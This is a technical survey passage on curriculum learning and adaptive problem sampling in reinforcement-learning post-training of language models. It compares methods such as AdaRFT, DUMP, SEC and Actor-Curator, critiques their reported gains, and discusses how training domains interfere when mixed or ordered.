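| 1.5B, mostly easy | 38.5 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| 7B, mostly hard | 44.2 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| 7B, even | 44.7 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| 7B, mostly easy | 45.1 | 43.5 | 45.9 |

AdaRFT scored highest in all six comparisons, but each figure is from a single run, and much of the lead comes from AMC 23, a benchmark of 40 problems. On the even pool, AMC 23 contributes 2.5 points of the smaller model's 3.9-point gain over PPO and 2.1 points of the larger model's 2.2-point gain.

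PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to match the accuracy that AdaRFT reached partway through training. That comparison leaves out the computation used to score the problems' difficulty. Shi and colleagues had another model attempt every problem 128 times, which took 1.28 million rollouts, more than twelve times the roughly 100,000 in a PPO training run. The method therefore saves computation only if many runs share the scores. Difficulty ratings from GPT-4o take much less computation, and AdaRFT still outperforms plain PPO when it uses them, though by less.

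AdaRFT adjusts one number, which sets the difficulty of the next batch. Pant and colleagues argue that how fast to advance and how much earlier material to rehearse are separate decisions. Their controller starts from the E2H curve with pace and spread both at 0.5 and adjusts each separately. Every 100 steps, it tests the model on 100 held-out problems per level. For Countdown problems with two numbers, the model counts as ahead of schedule above 60% accuracy and behind below 30%. These thresholds are 30% and 10% for three numbers, 15% and 4% for four, and 8% and 2% for five.

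The controller computes a signal by adding the excesses over the upper thresholds, with more weight on harder levels, and subtracting the shortfalls below the lower thresholds, with more weight on easier levels. It subtracts half of this signal from the reference exponent of 0.5 to get a new target, then moves the current exponent 30% of the way to that target. Suppose the model scores 80%, 50%, 15% and 5% on the four levels, from easiest to hardest. It exceeds the upper thresholds by 20 points on each of the two easiest levels, which have weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the signal is 0.20. The target is then 0.40, and the exponent moves from 0.50 to 0.47.

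The controller widens the curve when the model forgets easy material, measured as a drop in accuracy on either of the two easiest levels from its earlier best. The widening is proportional to the larger drop, so a drop of 20 points raises the target spread from 0.5 to 0.7. Once accuracy recovers, the spread returns towards 0.5.

Pant and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown with four random seeds and the same number of training rollouts for each method:

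| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 47.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 26.4% ± 21.6 |
| Fixed E2H schedule | 44.5% | 41.9% | 19.2% | 34.3% | 35.0% ± 11.4 |
| Controller | 45.8% | 58.9% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 42.4% ± 14.0 |

The controller beat the fixed schedule on every seed, but Pant and colleagues rightly decline to claim statistical significance. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all four comparisons one time in eight. Pant and colleagues also used seed 42 to calibrate the controller, and most of the average gain comes from seed 43.

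Plain GRPO collapsed on two seeds. On the other two seeds, it averaged 45.1%, slightly more than the fixed schedule's 43.2%, so the fixed schedule's advantage over plain GRPO in this experiment came entirely from avoiding collapse. The controller averaged 52.4% on the two seeds where plain GRPO did not collapse.

In one timed run of each method, training took 12.9 hours with the controller, 11.5 with the fixed schedule and 10.8 with GRPO. The extra tests made training take about 13% longer than with the fixed schedule.

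It is also unclear which part of the controller helped. On seed 43, fixing the spread at 0.5 cut accuracy from 58.9% to 26.2%, even though the spread had stayed close to 0.5 in the original run. Such a small change seems unlikely to cause a 33-point drop by itself. The drop may instead reflect how easily these runs reach very different results.

### Making unsolved problems reachable

The strongest argument for starting with easy problems is that GRPO gets no gradient from problems the model never solves, and practice on easier ones can help the model start solving them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time, and only 5% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If practice on shorter problems alone raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the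 long problem 35% of the time, and 97% of groups contain both successes and failures, which GRPO can learn from.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, show mathematically that a model can progress from easy to hard problems without a schedule. They analyze a one-layer transformer that can already perform each single operation and has to learn to chain them. If it trains only on long chains, its initial gradient is exponentially small. When the training set mixes lengths, the short chains become learnable first, and progress on them makes slightly longer ones learnable. If the next length is many times greater than the last, training stalls on a long plateau and then jumps. Experiments with multiplication showed the same pattern. Progress was steady when the mixture included every number of digits, but skipping some led to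 long delays or permanent plateaus.

A model trained on an ordinary mix of problems may therefore learn the easier ones first anyway, which would help explain why sorting them from easy to hard sometimes makes no difference. The theory also suggests that filling gaps in the range of difficulty can matter more than sorting.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested what reinforcement learning adds to models whose earlier training data is fully known. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from different difficulty ranges. Their main measure was pass@128, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 128 attempts. A solution counted only if its intermediate steps were also correct, which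 largely rules out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts, and repeating this selection as the model improves.

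The model still needed basic skills before reinforcement learning. When pretraining included almost no examples from a setting, such as problems about a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. Transfer worked once simple two-operation examples made up 1% of the pretraining data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that an extra training phase before reinforcement learning should supply such missing skills.

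Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, applied a similar idea to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They sorted problems by the number of attempts the model needed for its first correct answer: 1, 2–8, 9–32, 33–256, or more than 256. In each of three rounds, they measured the model again, fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 teacher-model solutions to problems near the limit of its ability, and then ran GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty.

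Average pass@256 across five models and three benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also count 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and report that 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, however, so 38 previously solvable cases became unsolvable. The starting count is also uncertain, because the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the paper's benchmark scores imply 53.

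These results don't establish that the curriculum created new abilities, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods. Cai and colleagues didn't test the curriculum and the solutions separately. The ranges also didn't consistently go from easy to hard. One model trained on only unsolved problems in the first round and on all levels in the last, while another trained on the same range of levels in every round.

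A model may also be able to solve a problem that it has failed 256 times. If its chance of success is 0.2% per attempt, it fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so the unchanged model would solve 40% of such problems in another 256 attempts. A model can also guess correctly on AIME, the competition behind two of the three benchmarks, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also uses a teacher, but it trains only on problems the model cannot solve and is designed to do as much of the training as possible without the teacher's guidance.

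In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) generate new problems during training instead of using a teacher. A level is a combination of settings for a problem generator, such as the number of dice and the number of faces on each. For a problem with $s$ correct rollouts out of $n$, they define *regret* as $1 - s/n$ if $s$ is at least 1, and zero otherwise. With eight rollouts, one success gives 0.875, four give 0.5, and none or eight give zero. Unlike learnability, regret is highest for problems that the model solves in only one rollout.

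The sampler picks levels with high average regret more often, and also revisits levels it hasn't used for a while. It sometimes changes one setting of a chosen level to create a neighbour, most often when the success rate is between 5% and 95%. It also occasionally picks a level at random. Nobody needs to rank the levels beforehand, because training shifts to harder levels as regret falls on the ones the model has mastered.

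After 500 steps on dice probabilities, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the best method using a fixed set of levels. Those methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps. Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from:

| Method on dice problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New levels at random, no memory | 23.4% |
| Fixed levels, chosen by regret | 31.2% |
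| Regret and random new levels | 33.5% |
| Neighbouring levels, without regret | 47.1% |
| Regret and neighbouring levels | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Most of the improvement came from creating levels slightly different from those the model was already learning, which provides the gradual range required by Huang and colleagues' theory. Choosing well from a fixed set of levels or adding random new ones helped little. In 200-step runs on three other tasks, the lead over the best alternative was only 3.7 to 6.2 points.

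On the hardest dice levels, accuracy reached 20.7%, while the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5%. Faro and colleagues tested only one answer per problem, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, so their results can't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems in hundreds of attempts. The controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues remains the best evidence for new ability, though that ability consists of longer combinations of known operations. In every method without a teacher, the model must produce a correct solution by chance before GRPO can reinforce it. A curriculum changes how long that takes. If it cuts the expected number of attempts from a million to a hundred, faster discovery is practically equivalent to new ability.

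### How schedules fail

A fixed schedule can raise difficulty faster than the model improves. In Shi and colleagues' runs with a steadily rising target difficulty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model at first solved well over half of each batch, but its success rate then fell below 50% and kept falling. AdaRFT held the rate near 50% by raising difficulty more slowly. Setting AdaRFT's target success rate to 20% or 80% gave lower accuracy than setting it to 50%.

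Staying too long on easy problems can be just as harmful. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with the cosine schedule solved 100% of the easiest Blocksworld problems and none at any other level, whereas sampling all difficulty levels equally brought it to 38.9% on the hardest training level. Parashar and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting: the model learns short answers that work only on the easiest problems and keeps using them on harder ones.

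A model can forget how to solve easier problems once training no longer includes them. After training in separate stages, the Qwen model solved 46% of the easiest Blocksworld problems and 58% of the easiest Countdown problems, compared with 98% and 96% after training on equal shares of each difficulty level. On MATH the difference was only one point, perhaps because harder mathematics problems also use the easier skills. AdaRFT has no direct protection against forgetting, since it measures success only on the current batch and wouldn't detect a decline on problems it no longer samples.

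Pant and colleagues' controller detects when an easier level has been forgotten and widens the sampling spread in response, but this does little to restore that level late in training. Halfway through, with the pace at 0.5, widening the spread from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the easiest level's share only from 0.8% to 1.1%. The hardest level's share rises from 17% to 26%, because the curve widens in both directions. Raising the forgotten level's minimum share would be a more direct remedy.

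Badly set thresholds can leave a controller inactive when accuracy is low. On seed 44, accuracy on three-number problems stayed low, but after step 200 the pace signal was zero and the schedule advanced at its normal speed. A score of 12% on these problems, for example, falls between the lower threshold of 10% and the upper threshold of 30%, so that difficulty level has no effect on the pace. The controller can also only move the midpoint of the curve between about 1.8 and 2.4, and the centre always reaches the hardest level by the end.

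A controller with more freedom carries the opposite risk, that the curriculum stops advancing. Pant and colleagues warn that overly strict settings can cause this deadlock, and they keep the pace within narrow bounds partly to avoid it. They also set the thresholds by hand, using success rates from the middle of reference training, so a new task would probably need a trial run first.

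## Samplers that learn which groups of problems to choose

The controllers above need someone to set thresholds and order the problems by difficulty. A sampler can instead try different groups of problems, measure how much training on each seems to help, and choose the most helpful groups more often. Statisticians call this kind of choice a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payoffs and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing a poor machine loses money, but a gambler who settles on one too early may never find the best. In post-training, each machine, or *arm*, is a group of problems, such as a topic or a difficulty level. Pulling an arm means training on problems from that group, and the payoff is a measure of how much the model learned. One batch usually mixes several groups in proportion to their sampling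 probabilities.

The average payoffs are fixed in the textbook problem but change during training. Easy problems have a high payoff until the model masters them, and hard problems have none until the model can solve some of them. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the sampler itself causes much of this change, because training on one group also changes the model's performance on related groups. Measurements therefore become outdated, and the sampler gets new ones only for the groups it chooses. It has to keep exploring throughout training, because if it dropped a group after early failures, it would have no measurements showing that the group had become learnable.

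### Advantage size as the payoff

*DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the average absolute advantage of a group's rollouts as the payoff, because a group with advantages near zero gives almost no gradient. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative advantages from cancelling out. Training already computes the advantages, so this payoff requires no extra rollouts. Wang and colleagues present this payoff as a lower bound on the length of the gradient, up to a factor for the model's sensitivity, but it is an upper bound because the contributions of different rollouts can cancel.

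DUMP gives each group $d$ the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \bar{A}_d + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n+1)}{n_d+1}}$$

where $\bar{A}_d$ is the average of the group's last 300 absolute advantages, $n_d$ is the number of prompts drawn from the group so far, and $n$ is the total for all groups. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for groups with few draws. This technique is known as an upper confidence bound, because the score is an optimistic estimate of the payoff. The sampling probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$, 0.1 by default, controls how strongly the sampler favours the top score.

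Suppose the sampler has drawn 1,000 prompts from three groups:

| Group | Prompts so far | Average payoff | Bonus | Score | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 16% |
| B | 380 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 3% |
| C | 20 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 80% |

Group C has the lowest measured payoff but would get about 103 prompts in a batch of 128, because that payoff is estimated from only 20 prompts. If its average payoff stays at 0.30 after this batch, its bonus falls to 0.34 and its sampling probability drops to 3% in the next round, while A's rises to 80%. If the new rollouts instead raise C's average to 0.90, its probability rises to 94%.

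The bonus works less well later in training, because $n_d$ counts every draw since the start. If the sampler abandons a group after 500 draws, the group's bonus rises only from 0.19 to 0.21 as the total grows from 10,000 to 100,000 prompts, although its last measurement is by then badly out of date. The theory behind DUMP doesn't cover such changes, because it assumes roughly constant payoffs. Under that assumption, Wang and colleagues prove that the sampler does nearly as well as training on the best single group for the whole run, which is a weak baseline for a curriculum.

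Wang and colleagues compared DUMP with uniform sampling by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 15 groups of 400 logic problems. The answer reward was 2 for correct answers, −1.5 for wrong ones and −2 for unreadable ones. They report that DUMP raised the average test reward from 0.90 to 1.17, but their figures for the 15 groups average 1.02, which is a gain of about 3 percentage points in accuracy, assuming the answers were readable. DUMP did better on nine groups, worse on four and the same on two. With a 3-billion-parameter model and five groups of mathematics problems, the average reward rose from −0.59 to −0.43, entirely because of competition problems from before 2005.

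Wang and colleagues also tested a version that always chose the group with the highest score. On puzzles of twelve different sizes, it settled on one group early and did worse than DUMP. After 100 steps, its reward on the largest puzzles was −1.38, compared with −1.16 for DUMP. The bonus alone therefore didn't provide enough exploration. They give no timings, but updating a few averages takes negligible time compared with generating rollouts.

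*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same payoff with a simpler update. Its method, SEC, keeps a running average $Q$ of each group's absolute advantage. As with the running success rates described earlier, each update gives new evidence a weight of $\alpha$. SEC then samples groups in proportion to $e^{Q/\tau}$. It gives no bonus to rarely tried groups, so exploration depends entirely on the temperature $\tau$. GRPO's normalization keeps the average absolute advantage between 0 and 1. With $\tau = 1$, which Chen and colleagues used for their smaller model, the most favoured group is therefore at most 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the least favoured. With $\tau = 0.2$, which they used for the larger model on one task, the ratio can reach 148.

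For right-or-wrong rewards, Chen and colleagues show that the expected payoff of a problem with success rate $p$ is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. The formula assumes very large groups of rollouts, and gives 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.44 at $p = 0.05$. With eight rollouts, the averages fall to 0.93 and 0.23. The drop is larger for the harder problem because most of its groups contain no correct answer. SEC therefore undervalues hard problems more than the formula implies.

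The experiments used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models. For each of three puzzles, the models trained on the three easiest difficulty levels, with 10,000 problems per level. The table shows accuracy (%) on a harder fourth level and, for models trained on MATH, on the AIME 2024 competition.

| Test | 3B, random | 3B, easy to hard | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, easy to hard | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
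| Countdown | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D (finding rules) | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

SEC beat random sampling on every test in the table for the smaller model, but did slightly worse on two of the puzzles for the larger one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from harder problems, so it needs a curriculum less. The 33% relative gain they report for the smaller model on AIME amounts to less than one problem out of 30. They also tuned $\alpha$ and $\tau$ separately for different tasks and models, whereas random sampling has nothing to tune. Like DUMP, SEC needs no extra rollouts.

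Another run mixed the three puzzles and used nine groups, one for each combination of puzzle and level. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from 25.1% to 32.7% on ARC-1D and from 25.4% to 31.2% on Zebra, but only from 41.8% to 42.8% on Countdown.

### Measuring the improvement itself

A large advantage shows that an update could change the policy, but the change may not improve it. *Actor-Curator* describes a payoff that measures the effect of the update. Once the training program has updated the policy, it computes how likely the new policy is to write each of the old rollouts. For a problem with $m$ rollouts, the estimated improvement is

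$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\, A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ minus the average reward. If one of four rollouts is correct, the advantages are 0.75 and three times −0.25. Before the update, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. If the update makes the correct rollout 20% more likely and the wrong ones 5% less likely, the estimate is (1.2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.95 × 0.25)/4, or about 0.047. The success rate on this problem has then risen by an estimated 4.7 percentage points. If the update leaves the probabilities unchanged, the estimate is zero, however large the advantages were.

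The arms here are single problems, up to 30,000 of them, so most have no measurements of their own. A second language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the *curator*, scores each problem from its text, so evidence from one problem can inform the scores of similar ones. At each step, the program draws 2,048 candidates at random, and the curator's scores determine which 256 the policy trains on. The curator's training imitates mirror descent, a rule that multiplies the probability of a chosen problem by $e^{\eta \hat{U}}$ and then rescales all the probabilities. Here $\eta$ is a step size, and $\hat{U}$ is the estimated improvement divided by the probability of choosing the problem. Because of this division, a problem with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times as much when it is chosen, which compensates for the times it isn't chosen and provides no feedback.

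The guarantee for this rule allows payoffs to change, unlike DUMP's. It bounds the total shortfall against the best available problems by a multiple of $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $V$ is the total change in payoffs. If payoffs keep changing at a steady rate, $V$ and the bound both grow in proportion to $T$, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average shortfall per step approaches zero. The proof also applies to an idealized table of probabilities rather than a neural curator.

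The next table shows the best accuracy (%) that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached within the first 100 steps. Prompt Curriculum Learning, described in the section on difficulty estimates, predicts success rates with a value model.

| Test | Uniform | SEC | Prompt Curriculum Learning | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
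| ARC-1D | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

*Actor-Curator* has a large lead on ARC-1D and a lead of two problems on AIME, but uniform sampling did best on MATH500. Replacing the payoff with the absolute advantage lowered performance, which suggests that the payoff, and not just the curator network, contributed to the gains. The overhead is larger than for DUMP or SEC. The paper's text states that it is about 9% of training time, but the measurements for two models and four datasets range from 9% to 19% and average 13%.

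*Ladders of Thought* (2026) groups problems by the number of reasoning steps they need and measures progress on problems outside the training set. A group's payoff is its current validation accuracy minus a moving average of its earlier accuracy, so a rise from an average of 40% to 46% gives a payoff of 0.06. The update rule is the same as SEC's. This payoff is closer to the goal of training, but it requires regular validation runs and is noisy. With 200 validation problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which could easily exceed the real gain between two checks. If accuracy on a group falls below its moving average, the payoff is negative, so the sampler chooses that group less often just when the model is forgetting it.

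### Groups found in the model's representations

DUMP and SEC depend on existing labels for topic, source or difficulty, while Adaptive Data Scheduling, from Xu and colleagues, creates its own groups. Before training, the method runs the model on each problem and its solution, then averages the model's last-layer activations to get one vector per problem. A standard clustering algorithm sorts these vectors into 64 clusters, many of which correspond to recognizable topics such as calculus or geometry.

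Each training step draws four clusters and uses 32 problems from each. The sampler scores each cluster by its success rate. A cluster's target probability is its success rate divided by the sum of all the success rates, and each update moves the current probability 30% of the way towards the target. If three clusters have success rates of 60%, 30% and 10%, one update moves their probabilities from a third each to 41%, 32% and 26%.

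By itself, this rule would give the most training to topics the policy has already mastered. Two other rules counteract this. Within each cluster, the difficulty ranking described earlier favours problems the policy solves about half the time. And once the policy has trained on every problem in a cluster, the sampler skips that cluster until the next epoch.

Xu and colleagues trained three models on 11,500 mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics and two science benchmarks. Their method's average accuracy exceeded GRPO's by 6.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 7.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Preparing the clusters and rankings took 16 to 27 minutes, the same time as three to nine training steps. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because the scoring accepts only answers in the required format.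 After GRPO, the smallest model scored 20% on a four-choice science test, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Experiments with parts of the method replaced show how much the choice of clusters matters for the smallest model:

| Scheduler | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 21.6% |
| Full method, but favouring clusters with success rates near 50% | 25.5% |
| Full method with random clusters | 26.6% |
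| Fixed easy-to-hard order, no clusters | 26.8% |
| Adaptive choice of clusters, random problems within them | 26.9% |
| Problems near 50% success, no clusters | 27.1% |
| Full method | 28.1% |

Learning which clusters to choose gained only 1.0 point over selecting problems by difficulty. A fixed easy-to-hard order achieved 5.2 points of the full method's 6.5-point gain over uniform sampling, so most of that gain doesn't depend on a bandit.

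Bayesian Manifold Curriculum, a method from McKenzie and colleagues, repeatedly clusters the policy's activations to arrange problems in a tree, with broad problem types near the top, narrower ones below them and single problems at the bottom. For every branch, it stores an estimated payoff and the uncertainty of that estimate. The payoff is the variance of a problem's rewards. The sampler uses Thompson sampling from the top of the tree down. At each level, it draws a random value for each branch based on the branch's estimate and uncertainty, then follows the branch with the highest value until it reaches a single problem. If one branch has an estimate of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and another has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sampler picks the second about 26% of the time.

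After the rollouts, the method updates its estimates for the problems in the batch and recomputes every branch above them, giving more weight to the more certain estimates. A useful result on one geometry problem therefore makes the method more likely to choose related problems. The method also increases the uncertainty of its estimates for problems that the policy hasn't tried for a long time, a correction that DUMP lacks.

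They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems. After a first pass through all the problems, adaptive sampling produced about 40% more prompts with mixed results than uniform sampling did. It took only slightly longer than uniform sampling, while dynamic sampling took much longer. But a version that estimated each problem separately, without the tree, produced about as many prompts with mixed results. The tree mainly gave rarer types of problem more training. No sampler was best on every benchmark for the larger model. The full method did well on science questions, which were absent from training, but fell behind on several mathematics tests.

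### What the payoffs mistake for learning

The payoffs differ most on groups from which the model can learn nothing. The table shows what each payoff would be for three such groups, assuming that training on other groups does not affect them.

| Payoff | Random rewards | Half always solved, half never | All always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute advantage (DUMP, SEC) | Near the maximum | Zero | Zero |
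| Reward variance (Bayesian Manifold Curriculum) | Near the maximum | Zero | Zero |
| Success rate (Adaptive Data Scheduling) | Medium | Medium | Maximum |
| Estimated improvement (Actor-Curator) | Above zero | Zero | Zero |
| Validation gain (*Ladders of Thought*) | Zero on average | Zero | Zero |

Random rewards are the most serious problem for the first two payoffs, and they also mislead samplers based on learnability. As the model masters the useful groups, the sampler increasingly chooses the group with random rewards. Partial rewards can have a similar effect. In the puzzle experiments, Chen and colleagues gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. If half the rollouts for a problem get each reward, GRPO turns the rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The problem then has the highest possible payoff even though no answer is correct,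 and the model learns only formatting from it.

The estimated improvement is less reliable than *Actor-Curator* suggests. The paper's proof that the estimate is unbiased treats the new policy as independent of the rollouts, but training computes the update from those same rollouts. If the rewards were coin flips, the update would make the lucky rollouts more likely and the unlucky ones less likely, so the estimate would be positive even though the expected reward on fresh rollouts hadn't changed. Scoring the update on a second set of rollouts would remove this bias but require more generation.

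A validation gain avoids both errors, but it can credit the wrong group. If training on algebra also improves geometry, the geometry group gets a payoff for progress that the algebra problems produced. The other payoffs measure only what happens on the chosen problems, so they miss effects elsewhere. *Actor-Curator* weights each problem's improvement by its share of the evaluation data. According to its appendix, the sum of these weighted improvements equals the total improvement only if training on one problem doesn't affect the others. The gradient-based scores described earlier do compare a problem with a separate target, but they require extra gradient computations.

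McKenzie and colleagues tested the effect of the target by making their sampler favour branches containing problems similar to a chosen benchmark. Targeting AIME 2024 improved results on English-language competition mathematics, while targeting the whole set of benchmarks produced broader gains that included Chinese mathematics tests. The share of prompts with mixed rewards and the average reward variance were nearly the same in both cases, so the payoff could not be used to predict which abilities would improve. Because the sampler used the benchmark problems to choose training data, these scores are not a clean test of generalization.

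## Mixing and ordering task domains

A general assistant has to learn mathematics, code, instruction following, conversation, safe behaviour and agent tasks, which involve many steps and the use of tools. Developers of recent open models mostly set each domain's share of training by hand, though a learned sampler could do this. They also choose between *joint* training, where each batch mixes the domains, and *sequential* training, where the model finishes one domain before starting the next.

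### How domains interfere

Domains interfere when training on one makes the model worse at another. As with single prompts, the effect of a small step is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose the reward gradients are (3, 1) for mathematics and (−1, 2) for instruction following. A step on mathematics alone improves mathematics by 10 units and changes instruction following by −1. A step along the average of the two gradients, (1, 1.5), improves mathematics by 4.5 and instruction following by 2, so each domain improves more slowly than it would if trained alone.

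Order makes no difference in this approximation, because one step on each domain gives the same totals as two joint steps (9 and 4). In practice, order matters because a long stage changes the gradients and, in reinforcement learning, the rollouts. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) makes the related point that comparing gradients at a single point isn't enough to diagnose interference between successive steps.

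That study also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four domains, separately and jointly. The joint run scored clearly lower than the single-domain runs in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly lower in code. Such a gap can reflect dilution as well as interference between domains, because a joint run with equal domain shares and the same number of steps trains on only a quarter as many prompts from each domain.

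Sequential training can do much more damage. *ACLArena* (2026) trained a model on mathematics, then web search, then e-commerce, then instruction following. Mathematics training helped with search, raising accuracy on a question-answering benchmark from 13.3% to 22.0%, and search training raised it to 45.2%. E-commerce training then cut it to 14.6% and reduced AIME accuracy from 23.3% to 6.0%. Instruction-following training brought the question-answering score back to 33.5%, so the e-commerce stage had probably suppressed much of the search skill without erasing it.

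*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) tested chat and mathematics in both orders, with two epochs of reinforcement learning on each. Training on the later domain typically reduced performance on the earlier one. Training on the earlier domain could also limit gains on the later one, an effect the paper calls rigidity. A possible cause is that the model's responses become nearly identical across attempts, so fewer groups have mixed rewards.

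*When Domains Interact* (2026) tested all six orders of mathematics, science and puzzles, and all six with logic in place of puzzles. Orders with mathematics before science consistently beat those with science first. The worst order in the logic experiment (science, then mathematics, then logic) averaged about 56% accuracy.

### Waiting time and response length

Checking a mathematics answer is almost instant, but code has to run against test cases, and a software engineering task needs a long series of actions. In synchronized training, a batch that mixes domains has to wait for its slowest item. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, give this as one of the main reasons for training NVIDIA's models one domain at a time. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes mostly joint training, with a separate stage for software engineering because those rollouts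 are so slow.

Better training software has weakened this argument. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that responses averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of 32,000. Waiting for the longest response in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the computation used for generation, so the system starts a new response as soon as another finishes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also describes asynchronous training and moves software engineering back into the joint stage.

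Sequential training also allows a separate length limit for each domain. Wang and colleagues' models could write up to 12,000 tokens during RLHF and up to 48,000 for code. For mathematics, the limit on the smaller models rose from 24,000 to 32,000 and then 40,000. The 24,000 limit cut off 30–50% of responses at first, but only about 15% after about 100 steps, when the models had learned to reason more briefly. The final extension raised accuracy on the hardest AIME problems from about 30% to 40%. Joint runs tend to use one limit for all domains. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, used 49,000 tokens throughout.

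### One domain at a time

Wang and colleagues ordered their stages from general to specialized: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. The table shows their 8-billion-parameter model's scores (in %) across these stages.

| After | Chat (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
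| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Code and software | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

RLHF raised the code score by 10.5 points without any code prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to shorter, less repetitive responses, which leave more room for useful reasoning. RLHF also lowered the instruction-following score by 20.7 points, but the next stage raised it above its level before RLHF. Every score in the table ended within 2.2 points of its peak.

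They argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model generates its own training data, so old behaviours keep appearing and survive if they still earn reward. This can't be the whole explanation, since forgetting also occurred with reinforcement learning in the chat and mathematics experiment. Their choice of data probably helped too, as they removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from RLHF after early experiments showed that leaving mathematics in lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 2%.

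There is little evidence for this particular order. Wang and colleagues report much worse results when RLHF and instruction following were reversed, but give no figures. Skipping the instruction-following stage before mathematics made almost no difference. Comparisons with other developers' models can't isolate the schedule's effect, because the data and starting models also differ. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) takes a nearly opposite order from an earlier method, going from code and mathematics to question answering and creative writing.

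*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's next model in the series, changed the order to put instruction following first and RLHF later, because instruction-following training harmed chat quality, while the new version of RLHF hardly affected instruction following. The general rule is to put the more damaging stage first, so that the later one can repair the harm. But the damage depends on how a stage is run as well as on its domain. RLHF ran for about 800 steps with no drift penalty in the first model, and for about 30 steps with a penalty and a different reward model in the second. Any of these changes could explain why RLHF stopped harming instruction following.

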